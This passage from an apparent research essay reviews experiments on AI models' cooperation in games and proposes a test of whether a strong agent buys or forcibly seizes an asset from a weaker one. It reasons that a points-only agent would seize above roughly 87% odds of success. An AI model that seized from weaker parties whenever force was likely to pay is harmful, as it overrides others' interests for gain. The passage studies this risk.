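Small changes to an experiment can also affect how models behave. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of a game's history models could see. One model, Llama-4-Scout, cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma, however much history it had. In another game, its cooperation rate jumped between 0% and 100% as the amount of history changed. Other results were steadier. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found much the same behavior when they changed the rules and wording for two of their models, and telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in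 Anthropic's market. Still, a single cooperation rate is a weak basis for predicting what a model will do in other settings.

The most important gap is that none of these experiments made a system choose between trade and seizure, because agents could not trade in Gathering or use force in the negotiations. A more direct test would give a strong agent both options and vary its chance of success at seizure. Suppose a weaker agent owns something worth 10 points to the stronger one and will sell it for 4 points. The stronger agent could instead try to seize it, but would lose 20 points if it failed. An agent that cared only about points would seize it if the chance of success were above about 87%, and buy it otherwise.

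If a model kept buying at 99%, something other than its score would be restraining it. The restraint could come from real concern for the weaker agent or from a habit of playing fair in games, and the experiment couldn't show which would govern the model's behavior once it could take something that mattered.
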